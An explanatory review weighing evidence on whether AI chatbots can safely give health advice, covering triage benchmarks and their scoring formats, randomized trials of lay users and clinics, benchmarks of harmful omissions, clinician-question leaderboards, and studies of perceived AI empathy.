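The 52% figure comes from a small part of the test. Only four of the 60 vignettes had "emergency department now" as the sole acceptable answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. For each condition, one vignette included measurements and the other gave only symptoms. ChatGPT Health was tested on 16 versions of each vignette and under-triaged 33 of the 64 cases. It failed on 28 of the 32 asthma cases (88%) and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis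 cases (16%). It did well on strokes and severe allergic reactions, but these were not among the four vignettes.

The 64 answers are also worth far fewer than 64 independent tests, because versions of the same vignette tend to succeed or fail together. If $m$ answers come from each vignette and the correlation between them is $\rho$, then $n$ answers carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

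independent ones. With 16 answers per vignette and a correlation of 0.5 (an assumed value), the 64 answers are worth about 7.5. The 95% margin of error on the 52% then grows from about 12 percentage points to about 36.

### Letters and sentences

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the result came from the way the test asked its questions. The original exam-style prompts made the AI choose A for staying home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. It had to rely only on the message and could not ask questions. OpenAI, by contrast, counts recognizing when more context is needed as part of a good health answer.

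The team, led from Macquarie University in Sydney, ran two studies. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, so the team tested other leading models.

The first study tested five models on 17 new cases. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% when the models read ordinary patient messages and answered in their own words. The effect was much larger in the asthma case. When the team changed only the form of the answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from recommending emergency care in none of 25 runs to all 25, Gemini 3 Flash from 24% to 100%, and GPT-5.2 from 16% to 100%. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

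An early version of the paper contained only this study and concluded that the format caused the failures, not the models' ability. The current version adds a second study that contradicts that conclusion as a general rule, and its title now includes the phrase "not only model capability".

The second study gave six models one plain version of each of the original 60 vignettes and compared four formats. For two of the formats, an LLM rewrote the vignettes in the style of a patient without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency.

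| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without the exam rules | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time free text scored slightly worse than the original exam format, and patients' language combined with a letter scored best. On the four emergencies, under-triage with free text rose back to about the original headline rate.

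The free-text answers were less alarming than that figure suggests. The AI judges had to assign each answer a letter on the urgency scale, and every answer that fell short got a C. In the symptoms-only cases, the models had typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For suspected ketoacidosis, they also advised checking glucose and ketones immediately and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or couldn't be measured. The scale has no letter for such advice because it has no option between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours".

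Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient would check or report, and 37% included a question. The test graded these first replies as final answers.

But we can't attribute the whole difference to scoring, because the models wrote a new answer for each format and may have given less urgent advice in some formats than in others. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their design can't separate the two explanations. The format also includes any instructions that come with the question. When the team asked models to think separately about how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed care, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90%, the best score in the paper, though in a single run.

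### What is left of the original finding

The evidence doesn't support the claim that AI misses half of all emergencies, because the miss rate depends too much on one diagnosis and on how the test collects its answers.

The symptoms-only asthma case is harder to dismiss. In every format, all six models mostly failed to send this patient to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health also failed to do so in 15 of the 16 versions, all except the plain one. The details added to the other versions may have swayed it, or it may have gotten the plain version right by chance. One answer per version isn't enough to tell.

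The seven systems may have agreed because they share a blind spot, or because the answer key is too strict. The physician who audited the replication thought the key was too strict, because the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. But here one doctor disagreed with three, so the right answer is best treated as unsettled.

Some evidence also supports the worry about friends and relatives who play symptoms down. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on all 16 versions of each of two of the emergencies. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 asthma versions and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis versions, and it was particularly unreliable when someone in the story minimized the problem. A worried patient might well repeat a relative's "it's probably nothing" to a chatbot.

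The replication doesn't affect the finding about suicide alerts, because it didn't test the product that shows them. The finding also doesn't depend on the letter scale, since an alert that appears less reliably as the danger grows is a fault no matter how the rest of the conversation is scored.

A fairer test of triage would let the AI ask questions and get answers. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*. They tested an assistant that their employer, the health company Verily, built on GPT-5.4-mini. A simulated patient revealed facts only when the assistant asked about them. The assistant recommended too low a level of care in 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%) and too high a level for 11% of less urgent patients.

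The 6.9% is far below 52%, but the cases, the scale and the model were different, so we can't attribute the improvement to conversation alone. The 6.9% is also above Verily's target of less than 5%. Real patients may be vaguer than a simulated one.

### Several problems in one patient

Triage ends in one decision, but caring for an older patient can involve many decisions that affect one another. Suppose a 78-year-old woman has weak kidneys, takes the blood thinner warfarin for an irregular heartbeat, and asks what to do about a painful knee. Ibuprofen, a common choice for knee pain, could cause serious bleeding and further damage her kidneys. If she also has a bladder infection, some of the usual antibiotics would increase the warfarin's effect. Physical therapy avoids these problems, but it is only an option if she can get there.

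Advice that is right for each condition can therefore be wrong for the patient. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of drugs, since $n$ drugs form

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Three drugs make three pairs, and ten make 45.

Computers are good at checking 45 pairs for interactions. Deciding which interaction matters most for this woman is harder, and so is noticing that nobody has mentioned when she last had her kidneys tested. Models do worse when such facts are missing. In the Macquarie replication, free-text answers were acceptable 84.7% of the time when the case included measurements and 72.6% when it gave only symptoms.

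Patients like her were rare in the AMIE study, which accepted only people with a single main complaint. In the study, 39% of participants said they were 50 or older, while people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed longer chats, partly because of their long medication lists and complicated histories.

Google has also developed AMIE to manage a disease over several visits. A second component looks up clinical guidelines, drafts several care plans and merges them into one, with references. Brodeur and colleagues report that in simulations AMIE managed disease about as well as primary care doctors, and in some respects better.

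A sample plan in the *Nature* paper's supplement shows what AMIE can still miss. The imaginary patient has a pheochromocytoma, a tumor whose hormones can push blood pressure dangerously high. AMIE's plan orders the hormone tests that could reveal the tumor, but omits genetic testing, which could be appropriate. It also doesn't explicitly consider whether the patient is already in a blood pressure crisis. The second gap seems worse because treatment for a crisis can't wait for test results.

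Performance is uneven in the same areas on other tests. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, none newer than 2025, on 690 scenarios designed to provoke mistakes. Results varied most on diagnostic reasoning, contradictory medications and ethical limits. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario. The study comes from John Snow Labs, which sells medical AI. GPT-5 did the initial grading, and clinicians who checked a tenth of the answers found that it tended to give too much credit to sympathetic replies that lacked a necessary safety step.

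PhysicianBench comes closer to the mixed-skill projects that freelancers do. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses it as one of its tests, describes it as 100 tasks that an AI agent has to complete in electronic health records across 21 specialties. Software checks whether the record ends up in the right state, and a rubric is used to grade the reasoning and the notes. An agent that reasons well but enters the wrong order would lose points.

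### Harm from advice that leaves something out

Advice that omits the warning about ibuprofen could harm the woman with the sore knee, even if every sentence in it is correct. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found with their benchmark, NOHARM, were omissions like this.

In NOHARM, three physicians rate each possible action from 1 to 9. Omitting an action rated 7 or higher counts as harm, and so does recommending one rated 3 or lower. The further the rating is from the midpoint, the more severe the error. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it as severe, which makes the reported rates of severe error conservative in this respect.

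The main score combines precision $P$, the share of the system's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall $R$, the share of needed actions that it recommends, both weighted by severity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A system that never recommends anything wrong but covers only half of what the patient needs would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.67. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision, which means they were better at avoiding bad advice than at giving complete advice.

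Some of these omissions would matter less in practice. Many involved counseling or follow-up, which Wu and colleagues suspect generalist doctors wouldn't always think to include in a reply either. A doctor reading the advice might arrange the follow-up anyway, but a patient reading it alone might not know anything was missing.

NOHARM also suggests two ways to reduce the harm. The four clinical search tools did better than the four best general-purpose LLMs. Combining models from different companies also helped, as long as a strong model reviewed the work last, presumably because the models made partly different mistakes. But every model did worse when a case was changed in physician-approved ways that should not have affected the advice. The two Oxford volunteers with the same headache had a similar problem.

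*IatroBench* (2026), which followed an analysis plan fixed in advance, also found more harm from omissions than from bad recommendations in all six models it tested. Claude Opus 4.6's average harm score was 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for bad recommendations, on a scale where an empty reply scored 4 for omission. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions, but that includes 18 empty replies out of 125, which the original plan would have excluded. Without them, its average falls to about 0.65, the lowest of the six. An Opus model did the grading, so comparisons between Opus 4.6 and the other models deserve some caution.

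### Doctors' questions and the newest models

For models newer than those in NOHARM, the most useful results come from HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark of questions from clinicians. Its predecessor, HealthBench, contained 5,000 conversations with patients and clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a rival diagnostic system, OpenAI chose the new version's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations physicians had with its chatbot, across 26 specialties. Physicians wrote a scoring rubric for each task.

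The first three results below, from May 2026, come from Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects scores. The others come from AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a leaderboard updated in October.

| Who wrote the answers | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.2 |
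| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.2 |

The physicians worked in the relevant specialty, had unlimited time and could search the web. A rubric lists what other physicians would want in an ideal answer, so someone who writes a short, sensible reply will miss many of the points. The physicians' low score therefore doesn't mean they were wrong more than half the time. The official score is adjusted for length, which should stop models from winning just by writing more.

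OpenAI's choice of tasks put its own models at a disadvantage. Cases that its recent models found difficult were about 3.5 times as common as in a random sample, according to Wizwand, and in about a third of the tasks physicians were trying to make the model fail. This makes the models' lead over physicians more impressive, but it also makes companies harder to compare, since Anthropic's models may not find the same cases difficult.

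But OpenAI designed the benchmark and sells some of the products it ranks, and GPT-5.4 graded the physicians' answers. The scores in the table may not all come from the same grader, so small gaps between models mean little. *MDIA* recommends treating these results as technical evidence that can't replace trials with patients.

In 78% of the tasks, the AI also has only one user message to work with. The message comes from a clinician, who has usually examined the patient and knows which details to include. Most people asking about their own symptoms have no examination to draw on and don't know which details to include.

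## What happens when patients ask a chatbot themselves?

The two headache conversations come from a randomized trial of what people get from a chatbot without a doctor's help. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and used ten scenarios written with doctors, ranging from a common cold to a bleed in the brain. They assigned each participant to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source. Most of the control group used a search engine. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the other options included the National Health Service website and personal experience. Everyone had to say what condition might explain the symptoms and where the patient should seek help.

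The table shows the results. The figures for each model and the control group's 47% come from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, which covered an early version of the paper.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
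| People using one of the three | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | No worse than with an LLM |

### Worse than a web search, or just no better?

Press accounts disagree about how the chatbot users compared with the control group. The paper's abstract says they were no better on either question, and many reports repeat that. Digital Health Insights' *Are AI chatbots worth it when patients aren't getting the right answers?* (2026) goes further and says neither difference was statistically significant. But the same article reports that the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if the control group succeeded 47% of the time, the chatbot users' odds were

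$$\frac{0.47}{0.53} \div 1.76 \approx 0.504 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{0.504}{1.504} \approx 33.5\%$$

This fits the published figure of "under 34.5%". Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that the gap between chatbot users and people who searched the web was statistically meaningful. A family doctor who worked on the trial says the same in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. So chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming the condition, and no better at deciding where to seek help.

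On their project page, Bean and colleagues claim that people are better off without chatbots. The trial supports this for naming the condition, but for deciding what care to seek, it only shows that chatbots didn't help. The decision about care matters more for safety, since someone who goes to the emergency room doesn't need to know what condition they have. However, the control group was also better at naming the most serious conditions, and chatbot users tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

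### Where the right answer gets lost

The first problem is that patients can leave out details the chatbot needs. The volunteer with the "terrible headache" didn't mention that it came on suddenly. Another participant didn't say where the pain was, and Command R+ missed the gallstones. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Andrew Bean says in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. Mahdi adds that people tend to give information bit by bit rather than all at once.

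A good interviewer would ask about details the patient had left out. When a volunteer described a headache with a stiff neck and a dislike of light, those symptoms were reason enough to ask how quickly the headache had started, but GPT-4o suggested a migraine. The models could also give too much weight to the wrong detail, and their answers changed dramatically when a participant mentioned having been in Saudi Arabia. In the 30 conversations that the team read closely, participants often gave incomplete or wrong information and the models sometimes gave misleading answers, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026).

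Even when the chatbot mentioned the right condition, it usually mentioned wrong ones too. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. That is about 0.75 correct suggestions per conversation, so at most 75% of conversations can have included one. The models alone scored 61 percentage points higher than the people using them. If the study counted "correct" and "relevant" in the same way, at least 20 of those points were lost because the chatbot didn't suggest a correct condition.

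The rest, up to about 41 points, disappeared between the chatbot's reply and the participant's final answer. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and about a third of those were correct. They did roughly as well as they would have by picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Some missed or forgot the right condition, and others saw it and ignored it.

This may be part of why web searches did better. A typical web page about headaches lists the warning signs, including sudden onset, so readers can recognize a symptom they wouldn't have thought to mention. A chatbot that answers only what the user typed doesn't prompt them to check for other symptoms.

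### What a consultation does differently

Medical schools have long taught a method for preventing these losses, the Calgary–Cambridge model of the consultation. The doctor builds rapport, asks careful questions, finds out what the patient fears and expects, explains the findings clearly, and agrees on a plan with the patient. The questions help the doctor get information the patient has left out. The explanation and shared plan deal with the later losses, because the doctor can settle on one recommendation and notice if the patient has misunderstood it.

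For the headache, the doctor would ask how quickly the pain reached its worst, and would send the patient to the hospital if the answer was "within seconds." The patient wouldn't have to know that the question mattered, or decide whether the cause was a migraine or a bleed. In the trial, participants had to lead the conversation with the chatbot, even though they knew less about medicine than it did.

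But doctors are taught to consult this way, and they may not do it as well on a busy day. Bean and colleagues had no group of volunteers who described their symptoms to a doctor, so their result shows how much chatbot users lost, but not how much of that loss a doctor would have prevented.

### Why simulated patients didn't predict this

Bean and colleagues also had LLMs play the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and neither the simulations nor multiple-choice medical exams predicted where people would fail.

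An LLM playing a patient has the whole case in front of it and tends to pass on the details in the words of the case. It also reads the whole reply and remembers every suggestion. A simulation therefore leaves out much of what went wrong when people used the chatbot. Exam questions leave out even more, because the relevant facts have already been selected. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between such prepared cases and a patient's own first description the "preformulation gap".

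Verily's assistant, which under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases, was also tested with simulated patients. The Oxford result is a good reason to expect it to under-triage more often with real patients.

### Would a newer chatbot do better?

OpenAI responded that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since fixed some of the problems. The models do date from 2024. However, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full case, so more medical knowledge could have raised that figure by only about five percentage points. A newer chatbot would have to be better at getting information from people and telling them what to do.

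The family doctor who worked on the trial writes that triage studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. The best-known of these studies, Mount Sinai's, involved no human users, which makes this support weaker than it sounds. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI defended ChatGPT Health in that case by saying that people are meant to ask follow-up questions and give more context. That still leaves users to supply the relevant details, and someone who doesn't know that sudden onset matters won't mention it in a follow-up question either.

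*CARE-Bench* (2026) gives a May 2026 example of how a newer model can still leave people unsure what to do. When a user wrote only "I feel dizzy", ChatGPT-5.5 sent a long reply that mixed self-care tips, emergency warnings and questions. Each part may have been sensible, but a dizzy person would have had trouble telling what to do first. The right advice depended on facts the model didn't have yet. Weakness on one side of the body would have meant calling an ambulance, while someone who had skipped a meal and recovered quickly might have needed only a snack and some rest. This single reply shows that the problem still occurs, but not how often.

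The Decoder also objects that the trial connected participants directly to the models, without the standing instructions that companies add to their products, and included no "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. The right instructions might well have made the models ask more questions.

The participants were also acting, which could have biased the result in either direction. People who are really ill can say where it hurts without looking it up, and they have more reason to read the answer carefully. But they also have to work out which of their recent symptoms are relevant, possibly while frightened, whereas the participants had a written description that already contained the important facts.

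### Chatbots that ask first

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested both points, real illness and better questions, on 13,917 US users of the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version behaved like an ordinary chatbot (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and let the user lead. The other four were instructed to interview the user. Two of these covered the standard topics of a medical history, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse, and two chose their own questions.

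The chatbot was counted as right if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis the person reported getting from a doctor or other health care provider. The versions that interviewed people were on average about 28% more accurate than the ordinary one. Those that followed the standard topics were right in 78% of cases, and those that chose their own questions were right in 72%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

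So a chatbot can be instructed to recover some of the information that patients leave out, which weakens the case for human doctors based on the Oxford trial. Breda and colleagues also had clinicians read 517 of the conversations and write their own lists of possible diagnoses, and the AI's lists were more accurate. But the clinicians couldn't ask questions themselves, so the comparison didn't test how well doctors diagnose in a consultation.

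The study has two bigger gaps. First, only 1,228 people, about 9%, reported a diagnosis, and they may have misreported what they had been told. Second, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the user understood or did next. In the Oxford trial, up to two-thirds of the loss happened after the chatbot replied, and we can't tell from Breda and colleagues' study whether a better interview would reduce that part.

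### Trials in clinics and communities

Patients no longer have to interpret a chatbot's answer themselves if they see a doctor afterward. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Patients either went straight to a specialist or first spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot, which took their history and wrote a report for the specialist. The chatbot ran on a small version of GPT-4, which was not a strong model even at the time.

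Consultations took 3.14 minutes with the chatbot, compared with 4.41 without it. Including the time spent reading the reports, the specialist spent about 3.4 minutes on each patient instead of 4.5. Patients who used the chatbot rated ease of communication higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44, and those who used it without help from staff did as well as those who had help. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have affected their ratings. The trial mainly measured time and patients' experience, and these measures don't show whether anyone got healthier.

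This fits the advice of Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor at Harvard who studies AI. He told NPR, in the story KIOS carried, that a good time to use an LLM is just before or after seeing a doctor. He discourages people from using one to decide whether something is an emergency.

Patients can also learn to use chatbots better. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave half of 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces video lessons of up to 30 seconds each on skills such as starting and steering a conversation. The people who had the lessons wrote longer conversations and showed more awareness of their health needs, with an average score of 2.95 compared with 2.34. The trial shows that the lessons helped, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot did, because everyone used it. There was no usual-care group because there were too few doctors, and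 those available didn't want their work recorded.

*Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients* (Hwang and Lee, 2026) compared two chatbots built on GPT-4o with standard care in a four-week Korean trial of dialysis patients. Patients whose chatbot used their own medical data had fewer unmet information needs about medication and diet than those with the general version. Their advantage over standard care was not statistically significant, but with only 14 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

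A Chinese trial comes closest to repeating the Oxford one. It randomly assigned members of the public to use DeepSeek (a Chinese LLM) or a search engine, and asked them to diagnose a case and choose the level of care. According to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, it finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, nearly five times as many as in Oxford. Its results don't appear to have been published yet.

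Google's nationwide trial has no results yet either. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, subject to ethics approval. The trial, run with Included Health, an American company that provides care online, will compare Google's AI with standard practice for real patients. In October, Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ*, a Vietnamese news report, still described a nationwide Google trial as about to begin, comparing visits with and without the chatbot's help. If clinicians stay involved, we would learn little, even from a good result, about people who ask a chatbot at home without seeing a clinician.

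### How many people ask, and what they ask about

Many people already ask chatbots about their health. A March 2026 survey by KFF, an American health research organization, found that 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the previous year, according to Qazinform's *Before asking AI about your symptoms, read this guide*. In a British survey, 43.7% of respondents had asked a chatbot a health question. OpenAI's figure of 40 million a day is harder to interpret because some reports describe it as questions and others as people.

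Most health conversations with chatbots are not requests for a diagnosis. Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟* reports that Rutgers University researchers analyzed 3.9 million chats from about 74,000 Americans and found that 22% of those they could classify were about health. Of these health chats, 20% were about emotional support, the largest group, and only 15% were about illnesses and treatments. Chats about illnesses and treatments thus made up roughly 3% of all the classifiable chats, though the sample may not be typical of American users. The Oxford trial therefore covers a small but risky part of what people use chatbots for.

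### Compared with what?

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots, although he doesn't think they can replace a doctor. He argues that care is expensive and hard to get, so for many people the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a relative's advice or none at all. He calls the chatbot's advice "substantially better than nothing".

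This is the right comparison for someone who can't see a doctor, and the Oxford trial partly tested it, since its control group had no doctor either but was free to look things up. If the alternative is a web search, the trial is evidence against Wachter's view, at least for 2024 models and for people with access to a good public health website. It doesn't test whether a chatbot is better than nothing. The comparison with web search is also changing, because Google now puts AI-written answers in its results.

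There is evidence that chatbots can help more than no treatment in mental health. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders improved more with an AI chatbot than those on a waiting list. That is the relevant comparison for someone who would otherwise be waiting. But the trial tested repeated support for a known problem, a different task from spotting a brain bleed in one conversation.

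Evidence of harm is mostly indirect. Qazinform describes a study of 888 chatbot answers to patients' questions that found unsafe advice that could lead to serious harm in between 5% and 13% of them. These figures don't show how many people followed the advice. ECRI, a patient safety organization, ranked the misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026, but that ranking is a judgment rather than a count of injuries.

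Individual cases show that people sometimes act on what they read. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old who read in a ChatGPT reply that bromide could replace chloride. He ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months and spent three weeks in the hospital with hallucinations and paranoia. A doctor could have stopped him by asking what he wanted the substitute for. When Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, but he found that their answers left out important things.

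The access argument also assumes that chatbot users would otherwise have gone without care, but some would have received it. In a King's College London survey that Qazinform cites, 15% of British adults said they had asked AI about their health instead of using a doctor or other service. Of those who had asked a chatbot, 21% reported that one of its replies had discouraged them from getting professional help.

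Suppose a chatbot keeps a share $q$ of its users away from care they needed, at an average loss of $\ell$ each, and gives everyone else an average benefit of $b$. It does more good than harm overall if

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,\ell \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{\ell}{b} < \frac{1-q}{q}$$

If $q$ were as high as 21%, the chatbot would do net harm whenever the average loss was more than about 3.8 times the average benefit. The loss from a missed brain bleed is far more than 3.8 times the benefit of a little useful advice, but most people who skip a doctor's visit don't have a brain bleed. The true $q$ is also probably well below 21%, since some of the people discouraged from seeing a doctor will have gone anyway and others didn't need to go.

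Where people have no doctor to see, $q$ is close to zero and almost any useful advice is a gain. But people in such places may find it harder to get good advice from a chatbot. In Li and colleagues' Chinese trial, the video lessons raised health awareness by 0.73 points among city residents but only 0.53 among rural residents.

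## Can AI supply empathy and a fitting style?

In 13 of the 15 studies covered by *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), raters judged a chatbot's replies to be more empathic than those of health care staff. Yet many people expect AI to be weakest at the human side of expert work, such as comforting a frightened patient or writing with a distinctive voice. The Topol Review, a 2019 roadmap for technology in Britain's National Health Service, called empathy and compassion an "essential human skill" that AI cannot replicate.

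### Three meanings of empathy

Suppose a woman writes to her clinic asking when her scan results will be ready and mentions that she hasn't slept since the scan. Whoever answers can show empathy by recognizing that she is frightened and by writing a reply she finds caring. They can also actually care about her and stay involved, for example by phoning after the results arrive.

Researchers could test recognition by asking the woman what she felt and checking whether the reply got it right. In the review's studies, other people instead rated how empathic a reply seemed, which mainly measures whether it reads as caring. Rating a text can't show whether its writer cares. Staying involved would be easier to study, since researchers can count follow-up calls, but nearly all of these studies covered one-off exchanges.

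*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a 2026 plan for a review of the field, says that health care tends to define empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. This definition doesn't require a doctor to feel anything, so the objection that AI can't feel holds AI to a higher standard than doctors. That is a fair point about a message on scan results, but someone facing years of treatment may want a doctor who does feel something.

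### What blinded raters prefer

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared physicians' answers to 195 questions on an online forum with answers from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. In blinded ratings, clinicians found 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations, according to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

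Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 studies using the standardized mean difference $d$, which is the gap between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow bell curves with equal spread, the chance that a random AI reply outscores a random human one is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The table applies this formula to the pooled results and to some individual studies.

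| Comparison | $d$ | Chance that the AI reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 studies | 0.87 | 73% |
| GPT-4, nine studies | 1.03 | 77% |
| GPT-3.5, four studies | 0.51 | 64% |
| GPT-4 and complaints staff | 2.08 | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 and forum physicians (Ayers) | 1.91 | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 and neurologists | 0.15 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 and dermatologists | −0.99 | 24% |

The results vary so much that the 73% average is a poor guide to any particular clinic. The GPT-3.5 average could easily be due to chance. Only the neurology study used a validated empathy questionnaire, and it found the smallest AI advantage of the 12 pooled studies that favored AI. But it covered just four patient emails, too few to show that the other scales overstate AI's advantage.

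The human competition was often weak. Some of the physicians were answering strangers on Reddit for free, and other studies compared AI with reception nurses or complaints staff. Only two of the 15 studies compared AI with clinicians who were replying to their own patients and could see the patients' records. GPT-4 did better in one, and the dermatologists did better in the other.

AI replies also tend to be longer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of medication advice in which physicians did better than ChatGPT, the physicians' median reply was 77 words and ChatGPT's was 186. In one study reviewed by Howcroft and colleagues, brief versions of ChatGPT's replies had no significant advantage over replies from plastic surgery staff. So raters are partly rewarding the room to say something kind, which a busy doctor may not have. That is an advantage for AI, but a clinic could get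 some of it by giving doctors more time.

Blinding may not work very well either. Evaluators in the medication study recognized the chatbot's replies in at least 98.6% of cases. Recognizing AI replies probably doesn't explain why AI scored higher in other studies, because people tend to rate a message lower when they think an AI wrote it.

Newer models still compare well with doctors on Reddit. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, tested two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians got more negative ratings than the AI replies on nine of ten qualities, including empathy. GPT-5 also got more negative ratings for empathy than Gemini did, so a chatbot's tone depends on which company made it as well as its age.

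All of these comparisons judged written text, and the review found no study that compared a chatbot's voice with a clinician's. They also leave out what a doctor can do in person, such as leaning forward, nodding or staying silent for a moment. But clinics increasingly answer patients in writing, and the comparisons are realistic for those replies.

### The same words with a different name

Outside blinded studies, patients usually know who wrote a message, and this affects how they judge it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, showed people empathic replies written by an AI but attributed some of them to a human. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated identical replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. The result held across different reply lengths,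 response delays and LLMs. Ratings also fell when participants merely suspected that an AI had helped write a supposedly human reply.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, measured separately how a reply's wording and its stated author affected readers' ratings. They labeled some of the replies used by Ayers and colleagues correctly and others falsely. Readers gave higher ratings to the AI's text, but also to any text labeled as a physician's. AI text labeled as a physician's received the highest ratings.

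If better wording is worth $a$ points and a human name is worth $b$, and the two effects simply add up, an honestly labeled AI reply beats an honestly labeled human one only when

$$a > b$$

The blinded studies measure only $a$. In an experiment that Howcroft and colleagues describe, people in online emotional support chats at first rated AI-assisted replies as more empathic than human ones. The advantage disappeared once they learned that AI had been involved, which suggests that $a$ and $b$ were about equal there.

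A clinic could try to get both benefits by having an AI draft messages for doctors to sign. This is honest if the doctor reads each draft and means it. But the benefit could shrink once patients know about the practice, since even suspected AI help lowers people's ratings.

### A bias, or a reason to keep humans?

People may prefer human empathy because they assume that a machine's words must be shallow, a prejudice that a few good experiences could change. Or they may care about what they can infer about the sender from a message. In that case, a patient can reasonably value a sympathetic note more from a nurse than from a chatbot, because the nurse's note is evidence that someone spent part of a busy day thinking about them.

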